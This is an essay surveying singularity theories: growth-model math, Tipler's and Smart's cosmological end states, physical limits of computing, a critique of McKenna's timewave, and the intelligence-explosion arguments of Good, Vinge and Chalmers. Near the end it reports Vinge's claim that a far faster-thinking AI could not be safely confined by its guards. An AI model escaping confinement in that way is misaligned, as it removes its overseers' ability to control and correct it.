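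Its main result is that, as with population, the infinity comes from treating time as continuous, and a model that moves in steps of fixed length stays finite at every date. Growth in such a model can still be explosive. If a quantity A starts at 1 and gains A² at each step, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous version is infinite by the time of the first step, but after a few more steps the stepwise version would be so large that the difference would hardly matter to anyone living through it.

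The paper's continuous fit to Modis's list puts the singularity in 2058, plus or minus 18 years. Its discrete model, which steps from one event to the next, predicts individual milestones in 2045 and 2065. The paper presents the second milestone, which falls after 2058, as evidence that the singularity is no barrier in a discrete model. But all these dates are 20 years too late, because the paper counts Modis's years before 2000 as years before 2020. Counted from 2000, the singularity falls in 2038 and the two milestones in 2025 and 2045.

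The forecast doesn't remove the singularity either, but only postpones it. Its steps run from one event to the next, and each predicted gap is about two-thirds as long as the one before. The gaps therefore add up to a finite total, with infinitely many milestones before about 2083 on the corrected dates. The claim that discrete models have no singularity holds for models with steps of fixed length, but not for this one.

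The table collects the singular dates that different methods give for the two lists.

| List | Calculation | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis's exponential fit | 2022–2023 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* | 2058 ± 18 (2038 after correction) |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* | 2016 ± 3 |

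The paper concludes that such dates are "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". The equations leave out whatever eventually slows a real system, such as a shortage of resources, so their singular date can't indicate when a slowdown will come. This is a good objection to Korotayev's interpretation. The paper casts equal doubt on forecasts of a great transition, which assume without direct evidence that present growth rates will continue.

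## Cosmological end states and the physical limits of information

Lists of milestones can't show where the acceleration leads or what will eventually stop it. Some thinkers have looked for answers in the nature of the universe. A few describe an end state that intelligence is heading towards, while others use physics to calculate the most any computer could do.

### Teilhard's Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, described the best-known end state in *The Phenomenon of Man*. The book came out in 1955, after his death, because the Church had refused him permission to publish it. Teilhard thought matter tends to organise itself into more complex forms, and that consciousness grows with complexity. Atoms joined into molecules, molecules into cells, and cells into animals with increasingly large and centralised nervous systems. Humans then added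 what he called the noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth.

Earlier species had mostly branched apart, but Teilhard expected humanity to converge. The Earth is a closed sphere, so a growing population can't keep spreading out, and people come into ever closer contact. He called the end of this process the Omega Point, a final unity in which individuals would become more fully themselves instead of dissolving into the whole, and he identified it with Christ. He offered no equation or date. Sandberg lists him among those for whom the singularity is a phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation.

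The biologist Peter Medawar wrote in a scathing 1961 review that Teilhard used words such as "energy" as metaphors while relying on their scientific authority. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later made a stronger argument against the idea of a built-in direction. Life began close to the simplest form possible, so it had room to become more complex but hardly any to become simpler. The complexity of the most complex living species would therefore tend to increase over time even if each lineage were equally likely to gain or lose complexity.

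### Tipler's collapsing universe

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, borrowed Teilhard's term to name his own theory, which is based on general relativity. Sandberg remarks that hardly anyone believes in infinite progress, and names Tipler's theory as the one possible exception. Tipler set out the theory at length in a 1994 book and summarised it in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007).

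He starts with a closed universe, which has a finite volume but no edge. It expands, stops, and collapses to zero size after a finite time. Its total energy is zero, because the negative energy of gravity exactly balances the positive energy of matter and radiation. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy approaches minus infinity, so the positive energy must grow without limit.

To use this energy, life needs differences in temperature, as any engine does. Tipler proposes that an uneven collapse would supply them. If the universe shrinks faster in one direction than in the others, radiation heats up more along that direction, and machines can run on the difference.

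Life in different regions of the universe also has to stay in contact. In an ordinary collapse, distant regions run out of time to exchange light signals. In Tipler's model, life steers the collapse so that light can travel all the way around the universe in one direction, then in another, infinitely many times before the end. He calls the final state, in which every region has been in contact with every other, the Omega Point.

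The last step is to fit infinitely many computations into a finite time. Landauer's principle, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at temperature T. That minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The number of bits a civilisation can process in this way is therefore at most

∫ (1 / (kT ln 2)) (dE/dt) dt

where dE/dt is the rate at which it spends energy. The temperature becomes infinite in a collapse, so, as *Universe creation on a computer* points out, the energy spent must become infinite too.

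For example, the universe's last second can be divided into stages lasting half a second, a quarter, an eighth and so on. If the temperature doubles from each stage to the next, so does the energy needed per bit. If the energy life can extract also doubles, life processes the same number of bits in every stage. As in hyperbolic growth, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time, so the total number of bits is infinite.

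Tipler argues that as the universe nears its final singularity, "experiential time", which counts the experiences life has, is a better measure than clock time. By that measure, he argues, life goes on forever. Sandberg notes that nothing comes after this singularity.

### Why Tipler thinks the laws of physics require life

Tipler claims that this future must happen. His argument starts from unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the present state of the universe fixes its past as well as its future, so information is never destroyed. Stephen Hawking had argued that black holes slowly evaporate and destroy the information inside them. Tipler infers that the universe must collapse before any black hole evaporates completely.

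Tipler then argues that the universe's collapse can't leave any regions permanently out of contact with each other. If it did, quantum limits on information would force the universe's entropy to zero, violating the second law of thermodynamics. But he holds that a collapse without such regions is infinitely improbable unless something guides it, and concludes that life must survive to the end to guide it.

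The weak point is Hawking's argument that evaporating black holes destroy information. According to Tipler, the astronomer Martin Rees objected that many physicists don't accept it. If the information escapes as a black hole evaporates, unitarity doesn't require the universe to collapse, and the rest of the proof is unsupported. In 2004 Hawking himself concluded that information survives. Tipler replied to Rees that other solutions need new laws of physics while his doesn't. That counts in his favour, but it is weak grounds for predicting the fate of the universe.

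### Accelerating expansion

In 1998, two teams measuring the brightness of distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists call the unknown cause dark energy. If the acceleration never ends, the universe won't collapse, so Tipler's unlimited energy supply won't exist. He accepts that his theory would then be false.

He first responded, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, that unitarity requires the acceleration to stop. In a universe that expands forever, only a black hole heavier than everything in the visible universe could avoid evaporating. This argument uses the disputed premise to dismiss the observation.

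By 2007, Frank Tipler had proposed a way for the universe to collapse even though its expansion is accelerating. He attributes the acceleration to the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass and which, he argues, can't settle into its lowest energy state while the universe contains more matter than antimatter. Our descendants would remove the surplus by converting matter entirely into energy. They would have a strong incentive to do so, because this would release far more energy than fusing hydrogen into helium, which converts only 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass. As the matter disappeared, the acceleration would fade and the universe would eventually collapse.

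But the matter has to disappear everywhere, and accelerating expansion prevents our descendants from travelling beyond about 10 billion light years. Tipler therefore concludes that other intelligent species must exist to remove it elsewhere, roughly one in each region of that size, but his only reason for expecting them is that his theory fails without them.

Tipler proposed a laboratory test of the physics underlying his scenario. He predicted that radiation left over from the big bang would pass through poor conductors more easily than ordinary heat radiation of the same temperature. The future of dark energy is also uncertain. In 2025 the DESI survey, which maps millions of galaxies, reported hints that dark energy is weakening. But weakening alone wouldn't make the universe collapse, and Tipler's scenario also requires life to control the collapse.

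### Smart's transcension hypothesis

In a chapter of NASA's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), the American futurist John Smart argues that intelligence keeps moving to systems that do more computing with less space, time, energy and matter, a trend he calls STEM compression. He expects it to end in something close to a black hole. In his article *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart claims that all sufficiently advanced civilisations follow this path inwards and leave the visible universe. He suggests that they might then meet inside merging black holes and help to produce new universes.

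His evidence is mostly a historical pattern of increasing density and miniaturization. Cells pack DNA tightly, cities concentrate people, and engineers keep shrinking transistors. He also cites research on the energy flowing through each gram of a system, which is up to about 100 ergs per second in stars and galaxies, 1,000 to 100,000 in plants and animals, and more in societies and machines. There is plenty of room for further shrinking, since the smallest meaningful length in current physics is 25 orders of magnitude below the size of an atom.

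Smart adds that outer space will become boring. He cites a 1981 estimate by the astronomer Martin Harwit, based on how often surveys find the same things again, which implies that astronomers could have found nearly every kind of object and event by about 2200. An intelligence looking for novelty would then do better to run simulations.

The pattern is real but holds only in some respects. Individual transistors have shrunk, yet companies use far more of them, in data centres that keep getting bigger. Energy use per gram is also a poor guide to intelligence, because a mouse uses several times as much as a human.

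Smart also mistakenly suggests that an intelligence inside a black hole would have the benefit of seeing the universe's whole future pass in almost no time. An observer hovering just outside a black hole would see events elsewhere speed up, but one who fell in would see only a limited part of the universe's future before being destroyed.

The hypothesis would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* contrasts it with explanations in which other civilisations never existed or destroyed themselves. But it works only if practically no civilisation stays behind. According to Smart, a single one that kept expanding would be enough to undermine the explanation. Tipler calculated that self-copying probes, starting from just one, could reach every star system in the galaxy within 100 million years using present-day rockets, or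 within a few million years at a tenth of the speed of light. He takes the absence of such probes as evidence that we are alone in this part of the universe.

Smart replies that transcension is part of the universe's development, as predictable as the growth of an embryo. This assumes that the universe develops like an organism, an idea he himself calls a "just so" story. He does make one testable prediction, that astronomers will find civilisations that leak weak radio signals for a while and then go quiet.

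Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, adds that advanced networks of minds become more ethical as they grow more complex, but concedes there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". When a reader asked what he meant by a network and what evidence linked it to evolution, Smart replied that this might be hard to answer well today. His hypothesis is best read as a guess about the direction of change.

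### The most a kilogram can compute

Smart suggests that this compression could reach its limit within hundreds of years, and cites calculations of the physical limits of computing. Those calculations are much better supported than any of the end states.

The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981, limits the information that fits in a region of radius R containing energy E:

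bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c is the speed of light, and E includes the energy equivalent of mass. For one kilogram within a radius of one metre, the bound is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits. Bekenstein reasoned that if an object exceeded its bound, dropping it into a black hole would reduce the total entropy of the universe.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated what an "ultimate laptop" of one kilogram and one litre could do. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, however its designers arrange the parts. For one kilogram, E = mc² gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Storage depends on the number of different states the matter can take, which Lloyd estimated by treating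 the matter as very hot radiation.

| One kilogram in the form of | Operations per second | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|
| Hot radiation filling a litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |

Nobody expects to build the laptop in the top row. Its memory would be at 590 million degrees, and correcting its errors at full speed could take about as much power as the Sun emits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* uses the effect of gravity on clocks to derive limits that are lower by a factor of a thousand for computers that do many things at once and a billion for those that work one step at a time. The ordinary-matter row is more realistic, but still far beyond any existing machine.

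The black hole is a problem for Smart, who cites Lloyd in support of his end state. Compressing a kilogram into a black hole speeds up communication between the parts, which helps with calculations that must be done one step at a time, but it doesn't increase the number of operations per second. The Bekenstein bound also shrinks with the radius, so the memory falls to about five petabytes, which fits in a rack of hard disks, and the black hole would evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Larger black holes last longer and hold more per kilogram, overtaking the hot litre at roughly the mass of an asteroid seven or eight kilometres across. Density therefore helps only with some tasks and at some sizes, which isn't enough to show that all intelligence will end up in black holes.

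### Counting the doublings that remain

If AI hardware now performs 10¹⁵ operations per second per kilogram, Lloyd's limit is 5.4 × 10³⁵ times higher, or about 2¹¹⁹, which leaves room for about 119 more doublings of computing per kilogram. The 10¹⁵ figure is a rough assumption, but an error of a factor of a thousand would change the count by only ten doublings.

The table shows how long they would take if the next doubling takes two years.

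| Ceiling | Doublings left | Years if every doubling takes two years | Years if each takes 1% less time than the last | Years if each takes 1% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's limit | 119 | 237 | 139 | 452 |
| A thousand times lower, for gravity | 109 | 217 | 133 | 390 |
| Ordinary matter | 83 | 166 | 113 | 257 |

The date at which computing reaches its physical limit depends on engineering and money. Under steady exponential growth, a thousandfold change in the limit moves that date by only twenty years, whereas a 1% drift in the pace of growth can move it by centuries. If computing per kilogram instead rose each year by an amount equal to today's level, reaching Lloyd's limit would take 5 × 10³⁵ years.

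Lloyd made a similar calculation for the computers of 2000 and found that they would take 250 years to reach the physical limits if Moore's law continued. He thought it highly unlikely that Moore's law would last that long, and called it "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". These limits are not evidence against a singularity this century, because computing could improve by a factor of more than 10²⁰ before reaching them. Limits within AI research itself could stop progress much sooner.

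### A ceiling for the whole future

Lloyd's limit applies per kilogram, so a civilisation could compute more by using more matter. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculate how far this could go if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. They imagine a civilisation that sends self-copying machines outwards at nearly the speed of light. The machines convert the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home.

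Accelerating expansion creates a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can reach us. Machines that a civilisation sends out to collect energy can travel only halfway to the horizon if the radiation they beam back is to arrive, so they reach an eighth of the volume inside it. Expansion also stretches the returning radiation, which loses seven-eighths of its energy on average. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

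The horizon also gives off faint radiation, which keeps space about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Cooling a computer below this temperature would take additional energy. Dividing the energy supply by kT ln 2 at this temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole future. Letting the machines compute where they are and send back only the results would achieve about a sixth as much.

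Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. The figure matches 399 doublings of eighteen months each, starting from a single bit. The world is well past that point, and if it already processes 10³⁰ bits a year, around 300 doublings remain, which would take about 450 years.

One loophole is reversible computing. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything. Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, considers this highly promising for a civilisation that wants to last forever. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, had already accepted that, under certain assumptions, such a computer could perform infinitely many computations with finite energy. But they argued that a conscious being must observe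 its surroundings and, since its memory is finite, erase some of what it remembers. This argument is strong for a mind that keeps learning, but weaker for one that is content to repeat itself. The 10¹²⁰ limit therefore applies to computing that erases information, in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating.

### Vopson's information catastrophe

Melvin Vopson, a physicist at the University of Portsmouth, compared the growth of digital data with a much nearer ceiling, the number of atoms on Earth. Vopson (2020), in *The information catastrophe*, starts from an IBM estimate that people produce 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes a day, which comes to N = 7.3 × 10²¹ bits a year. If production grows by a fraction f each year, the total after n years is

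(N/f)((1 + f)^(n+1) − 1)

The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Vopson also calculated when the data would take as much power to create as the whole world now uses, even at the minimum energy per bit, and when the data would weigh half as much as the Earth. The table gives his results in years from 2020.

| Growth per year | Bits equal atoms | Power equals present world use | Bits weigh half the Earth |
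|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 5,200 | 8,800 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 1,060 | 1,830 |
| 20% | 340 | 285 | 495 |
| 50% | 150 | 130 | 225 |

The power column is wrong because Vopson wrote world power use, 18.5 terawatts, as 18.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is a thousand times too high. With the correct figure, the times are about 4,500, 920, 245 and 110 years. The last column depends on Vopson's proposal that a stored bit has mass, which he acknowledges no experiment has confirmed.

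The comparison with atoms doesn't depend on that proposal, but it has other problems. The formula adds up all the data anyone ever creates, although people delete much of it. Vopson chose his 1% case partly to allow for this, and noted that growth may level off once population and access to technology stop rising. In Live Science's *Half the atoms in the planet could be digital data by 2245*, he nevertheless called his rates somewhat conservative, since one industry estimate put growth at 61% a year. At that rate, the number of bits would equal the number of atoms after about 135 years.

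Like the 1960 population equation, the calculation shows that a trend must end, but not when or how. Data storage would become expensive long before it used up the planet, and people would keep less. One bit per atom isn't a hard limit, because Lloyd's hot litre holds about a million times more per kilogram. But at 20% annual growth, raising the limit a millionfold would delay reaching it by less than eighty years.

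## Terence McKenna's novelty theory and the 2012 date

Tipler and Smart put their end states in the far future or gave no date. Terence McKenna (1946–2000), an American writer and lecturer on psychedelic drugs, expected his on 21 December 2012. He believed that the universe produces novelty ever faster, and he derived a curve of this process from the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination. Critics call the theory pseudoscience, and the date passed uneventfully. The theory is still useful to compare with the other accounts, because its curve seemed to match history although nobody had measured novelty.

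### Novelty and the concrescence

McKenna traced novelty theory to a 1971 stay at La Chorrera, in the Colombian Amazon, where he and his brother Dennis took psilocybin mushrooms. The brothers published it in *The Invisible Landscape* (1975), and McKenna promoted it in lectures for the rest of his life.

McKenna used "novelty" to mean complexity, or "density of connectedness". His 1987 article *Temporal Resonance* describes an early universe of plasma, too hot for atoms. As it cooled, atoms formed, stars made heavier elements, and carbon chemistry led to life, animals, culture, language and writing. Each stage took less time to arrive than the one before and kept the connections that earlier stages had made, so he said the universe conserves novelty. In *Terence McKenna's Psychedelic Compressionism* (2023), his biographer Graham St John reports a claim from the late 1990s that twenty years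 now produced as much novelty as a billion years had five billion years ago. That is a 50-million-fold speed-up, but McKenna had no unit for measuring novelty.

McKenna took the word "novelty" from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who used "concrescence" for the growing together of many things into one new thing, which he thought happens in every event. McKenna used "concrescence" for a single final event, in which everything becomes connected to everything else and history ends. He thought physicists had put the singularity at the wrong end of time, and he proposed an object at the end that draws the universe towards it, instead of an explosion at the beginning. The idea owes much to Teilhard's Omega Point, and McKenna described Teilhard as "me without drugs or immediacy".

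### From the I Ching to a curve

McKenna thought novelty rose unevenly because it competes with habit, the tendency to repeat what already exists. He looked for the pattern of their ups and downs in the I Ching. The book contains 64 hexagrams, figures of six lines, each broken or unbroken. Their traditional order, the King Wen sequence, arranges them in 32 pairs, in which the second figure is usually the first turned upside down.

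McKenna counted how many lines change from each hexagram to the next. The first has six unbroken lines and the second six broken ones, so the first number is 6. The next are 2, 4, 4, 4 and 3. Over the whole sequence, returning from the last hexagram to the first, he found exactly three even numbers for every odd one and no fives. When he turned a graph of the numbers upside down and laid it against the original, the two met at the ends. A computer search of more than 27,000 random orderings that kept the pairing rule found only four with all three properties, and he concluded that somebody had designed the sequence.

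This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because he chose the three properties after studying the sequence. The ratio of even to odd changes is also fairly common, since changes within pairs are always even and about 28% of the orderings that keep the pairs would have exactly this ratio. Even if the sequence were deliberately designed, that would not show that it describes time.

McKenna turned the 64 numbers into a curve by treating their graph and its upside-down copy as a single line of a larger hexagram. He placed six of these double graphs end to end, one for each line, which gave 6 × 64 = 384 positions. Over them he laid two double graphs three times as large, for the two halves of the hexagram, and one six times as large, for the whole. He called it "my assumption" that the ancient Chinese would have built such a figure. He pointed out that 384 days is almost exactly 13 lunar months.

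The mathematician Matthew Watkins, in *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?*, later condensed the rest of the procedure into one formula. Leaving out some plus and minus signs, it is

w = |S₁ + 3S₂ + 6S₃| + |G₁ + 3G₂ + 6G₃|

Here G is the gap between a graph and its upside-down copy, S is the difference between their slopes, and the subscripts stand for the small, medium and large sizes. At position 4, for instance, the small graph and its copy are 4 apart and their slopes differ by 3. The medium and large pairs coincide there, so w is 7. The 384 values of w run from 0 to 79.

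The last step repeats this pattern at every scale. In the 1975 book the curve was not yet a true fractal, a shape that shows further detail however far you enlarge it. Peter Meyer, a programmer whom McKenna recruited to write software for the theory, made it one, as Meyer (1999), in *History of the Timewave Zero Software*, recounts. If v is the jagged line through the 384 values, repeated endlessly, the height of the curve x days before the end is, apart from a constant,

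f(x) = Σ 64ⁿ v(x/64ⁿ)

where n runs over all whole numbers, positive and negative. McKenna called this curve the timewave. When it falls, novelty is increasing, and at the end date it reaches zero, the maximum of novelty. The table gives the lengths of its cycles and when each would begin if the end came at 6 a.m. Colombian time on 21 December 2012.

| Length of cycle | Start |
|---|---|
| 275,600 years | about 273,600 BC |
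| 4,306 years | about 2300 BC |
| 67 years | 8 September 1945 |
| 384 days | 3 December 2011 |
| 6 days | 15 December 2012 |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | 3:45 a.m. on the last day |

Each cycle is 1/64 as long as the one before, and all of them end on the same date, so infinitely many cycles begin before that date. The theory therefore has a finite-time singularity, which follows from the same arithmetic as the shrinking gaps between milestones.

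The formula also implies that f(64x) = 64f(x), so the curve must sink towards zero as the end approaches, whichever 384 values go into it. The hexagrams affect only the smaller ups and downs. Even if novelty has grown throughout the history of the universe, that is not evidence for the I Ching, because a curve built from almost any other numbers would show the same growth.

### How the end date was chosen

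The construction doesn't set an end date, so McKenna had to choose where to place the curve on the calendar. His first version counted from his mother's death in 1970, and the end it predicted didn't come. By 1975 he had a new starting point, 1945, when the Second World War ended and atomic weapons were first used. *The Invisible Landscape*, in a passage quoted in Meyer's *Terence McKenna's Timewave Zero Theory*, dates the last 67-year cycle from that year and says it would finish "around the year 2012".

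Meyer's *The Zero Date Reconsidered* (2014) reconstructs how McKenna got from the year to the day. McKenna assumed that a cycle begins with an event of great novelty, and judged the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 the most novel event of the mid-twentieth century. Adding 24,576 days (384 × 64) gives 18 November 2012. He then moved the end date to 22 December, close to the end of a Maya calendar cycle of more than 5,000 years. He chose that day because the winter solstice usually falls on it. The 2012 solstice fell on 21 December, which became the software's default date in 1990.

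McKenna gave a different account in 1987, writing that he had chosen the date because it gave the "best fit" between the curve and recorded history, and that he was amazed to learn later that the Maya had the same date. He may have chosen the year independently of the Maya calendar, but Meyer's account better explains why he moved the day by a month.

The move also damaged the argument from Hiroshima. Whatever the end date, the curve is almost flat for about three months before a 67-year cycle begins, and then rises towards habit. The bombing falls at the start of that rise if the end date is 18 November, and in the flat stretch if it is 21 December. The curve does not show a surge of novelty at the bombing in either case, although McKenna had used the bombing to place the curve.

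### The half twist

Watkins studied the software's code and met McKenna in Mexico in January 1996 to go through the construction. His main objection concerned the plus and minus signs left out of the formula above. The slope differences S₁, S₂ and S₃ change sign every 32, 96 and 192 positions. *The Invisible Landscape* didn't mention these sign changes, although its 384 values depend on them. Meyer had discovered them in 1994 and described them in a footnote to the software manual as "the mysterious 'half twist'", adding that the reason for it was not well understood.

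The half twist changes the results. Without it, the three slope terms at position 40 are −3, −3 and +6, which cancel, so w is the sum of the gaps, 23. The half twist turns the first −3 into +3, so the slope terms add up to 6 and w becomes 29. Two places where the graphs have exactly the same shape can therefore get different values, depending on their position in the sequence.

According to Watkins, McKenna agreed that he had to justify the half twist or give up the theory. McKenna couldn't remember why he had included it more than twenty years earlier. He suggested that it preserved a geometric property of the larger figure, but couldn't define the property. Watkins replied that the half twist prevented the values from reflecting the figure's shape. Watkins writes that by the end of the week McKenna had conceded that the theory appeared to have "no basis in rational thought".

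McKenna took the criticism well but didn't abandon the theory. He introduced Watkins's article as the strongest critique anyone had made of the timewave, and announced it to his audiences as "The Watkins Objection", according to the University of Exeter's *Psychedelic Colloquium Archive*. In *Watkins Answered*, he set out to retrace how he had turned the original graph into numbers, starting from the thirteen types of line it contains. He was still lecturing on novelty in December 1998.

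Others tried to repair the construction. The physicist John Sheliak reworked it using vectors, which record each line's direction as well as its length, and obtained a new set of 384 values. As Meyer explains in *The Four Number Sets*, by 1998 the software offered Sheliak's set and three others: the original, the original without the half twist, and one called Huang Ti.

In 2010, Meyer argued in *The Watkins Objection is Not Fatal* that the half twist might have come from a misunderstanding between McKenna and his first programmers, who were perhaps "all stoned". In that case, it could be dropped. Meyer thought the resulting curve was quite similar to the original and might match history at least as well. However, Watkins reports that McKenna looked at the curve without the half twist and agreed that it didn't seem to map novelty.

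The theory gains little support if only the original curve fits history, because the fit then depends on a step that nobody can justify. If several curves fit about equally well, matching history is too easy to be evidence that any of them is right. Sheliak's revision resolves the mathematical objection, but deriving the curve consistently from the I Ching still gives no reason to expect it to track novelty.

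### Matching a curve to unmeasured novelty

McKenna's evidence consisted of graphs with historical events marked on them. He relied especially on "resonances", pairs of periods in which the curve has the same shape at different scales. If the curve ends in 2012, the years from 1986 to 1990 resonate with AD 340 to 609, a period 64 times as long and 64 times as far from the end. His graphs mark the American presidential election of 1988 in the later period and the final collapse of the Roman Empire at almost the same point of the curve in the earlier one.

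Other pairs are harder to explain. Multiplying the distance from 2012 by 64 takes the Enlightenment of 1760 to about 14,000 BC, which McKenna labelled an "artistic explosion". It also takes the Black Death of 1348 to around 40,000 BC, when he recorded a flowering of the Neanderthals. He could pair a plague with a flowering because he didn't regard novelty as good. Scientific American's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?* lists wars, revolutions, famines, plagues and technological advances among the events he counted. With so many kinds of event to choose from, he could find something novel in almost any period. The curve is just as easy to fit to events, since enlarging any part of it reveals more rises and falls.

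Novelty theory offers no way to show that its curve is wrong. In a passage reproduced on the page for *The Fractal Time Software*, McKenna reads the curve as showing that novelty peaked around 2700 BC, when the Egyptians were building pyramids, and that habit then gained ground until about 900 BC. But during those eighteen centuries people invented the alphabet and the chariot and learned to smelt iron. If a critic had cited these inventions as clear evidence against the curve, McKenna could have replied that they counted for less than the habits around them, and no measurement could have settled the disagreement.

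Anyone could check von Foerster's population curve against census figures, and Modis could check whether the milestones his curves predicted had appeared. The timewave gives a value for every day, which makes it look even more precise, but there was no independent measure of novelty to check those values against. Its only prediction that could clearly fail was therefore the 2012 end date.

Meyer concedes that novelty is hard to define in a testable way. One possible test would be to ask historians who had never seen the curve to rate periods for novelty, then compare their ratings with the timewave and with the same curve moved to other end dates. If McKenna's date matched the ratings no better than the others, the apparent fit would have come from his choice of events.

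### After 21 December 2012

McKenna died in 2000, so others had to explain why his prediction for 2012 failed. St John suggests that the timewave may have been, in part, one of the most elaborate jokes of the twentieth century. That would fit McKenna's sense of humour, but he worked on the timewave for more than 25 years, and Watkins thought he was sincere.

Meyer argued in 2014 that only McKenna's estimate of the end date had failed, because the theory doesn't require a particular date. He then looked for a new one. He first considered whether the assassinations of Julius Caesar and John F. Kennedy resonated with each other, which would have put the end on 28 September 1995. He rejected this pairing because the new date had to be in the future. He next assumed that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were the most novel event in living memory and matched them to each of the three deepest falls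 in the last twenty years of the curve. This gave dates in 2005, 2010 and 2018, and he chose the only one that hadn't passed, 8 July 2018.

After that date also passed, Meyer concluded that there was no evidence for any particular end date. Without one, he wrote, the theory "has no explanatory or predictive usefulness".

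## The intelligence explosion: an argument from mechanism

Unlike McKenna's theory, the argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a cause, machines that design better machines. It doesn't depend on a historical curve, so you could reject every extrapolation of population, output or computing power and still accept it.

### Good's argument

The argument goes back to Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. I. J. Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. His reasoning has four steps:

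1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
3. It can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and machine intelligence soon leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

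None of these steps depends on a trend continuing. Step 2 is true almost by definition, and step 3 follows from it. So does the claim that the first machine can design a machine better than itself, because people designed it and it can beat their best designs. Step 4 is harder to justify because it assumes that each new machine will also be able to design a better one, which the first three steps don't guarantee.

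Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. Like Kurzweil and Allen after him, he expected designers to need a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, which turned out to matter much less than he supposed.

### Vinge's four routes and the prediction horizon

In his 1993 essay, Vinge adopted Good's mechanism and described four ways it could start. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. He thought that enhancing people would probably be much easier than building an intelligent machine from scratch, because human brains already work. So far, however, machine intelligence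 has advanced much faster than brain implants or genetic enhancement.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence require. His reasoning about what comes next doesn't depend on that trend, though a halt in hardware progress would delay the start of the process. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, it will be much faster and will include the creation of still greater minds in even less time.

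He also described how his prediction could fail. If engineers could not automate the design of better hardware, its improvement would level off in the early 2000s, leaving people with very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. Hardware has kept improving, and the period in which he expected the singularity ends in about four years.

The essay's best-known claim is that superhuman minds create a horizon beyond which people cannot predict the future. Vinge supported it with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, whereas humans can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would make the future as different from our past as we are from other animals, and people would have to discard their old models. He thought science fiction writers had noticed this first.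 They had once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations led to something unknowable soon.

The analogy supports a limited horizon better than a total one. With a limited horizon, people could not foresee what far greater minds would invent or want, but they could foresee some constraints on them. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hal Finney pointed out that even ants can predict some aspects of human behaviour, and suggested that general principles such as natural selection might still apply to far greater minds. Vinge himself made predictions about the period around the singularity. He argued that nobody could safely confine a mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards, and that competition between countries would defeat any ban on building one.

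### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers expanded Good's paragraph into an argument that critics could challenge one step at a time. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
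3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. He adds that the brain is a machine, which people could in principle copy. To support the second, he argues that people can usually improve on whatever method first produces AI. Copying a brain neuron by neuron is an exception, since a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original, but researchers could use such copies to find a better method.

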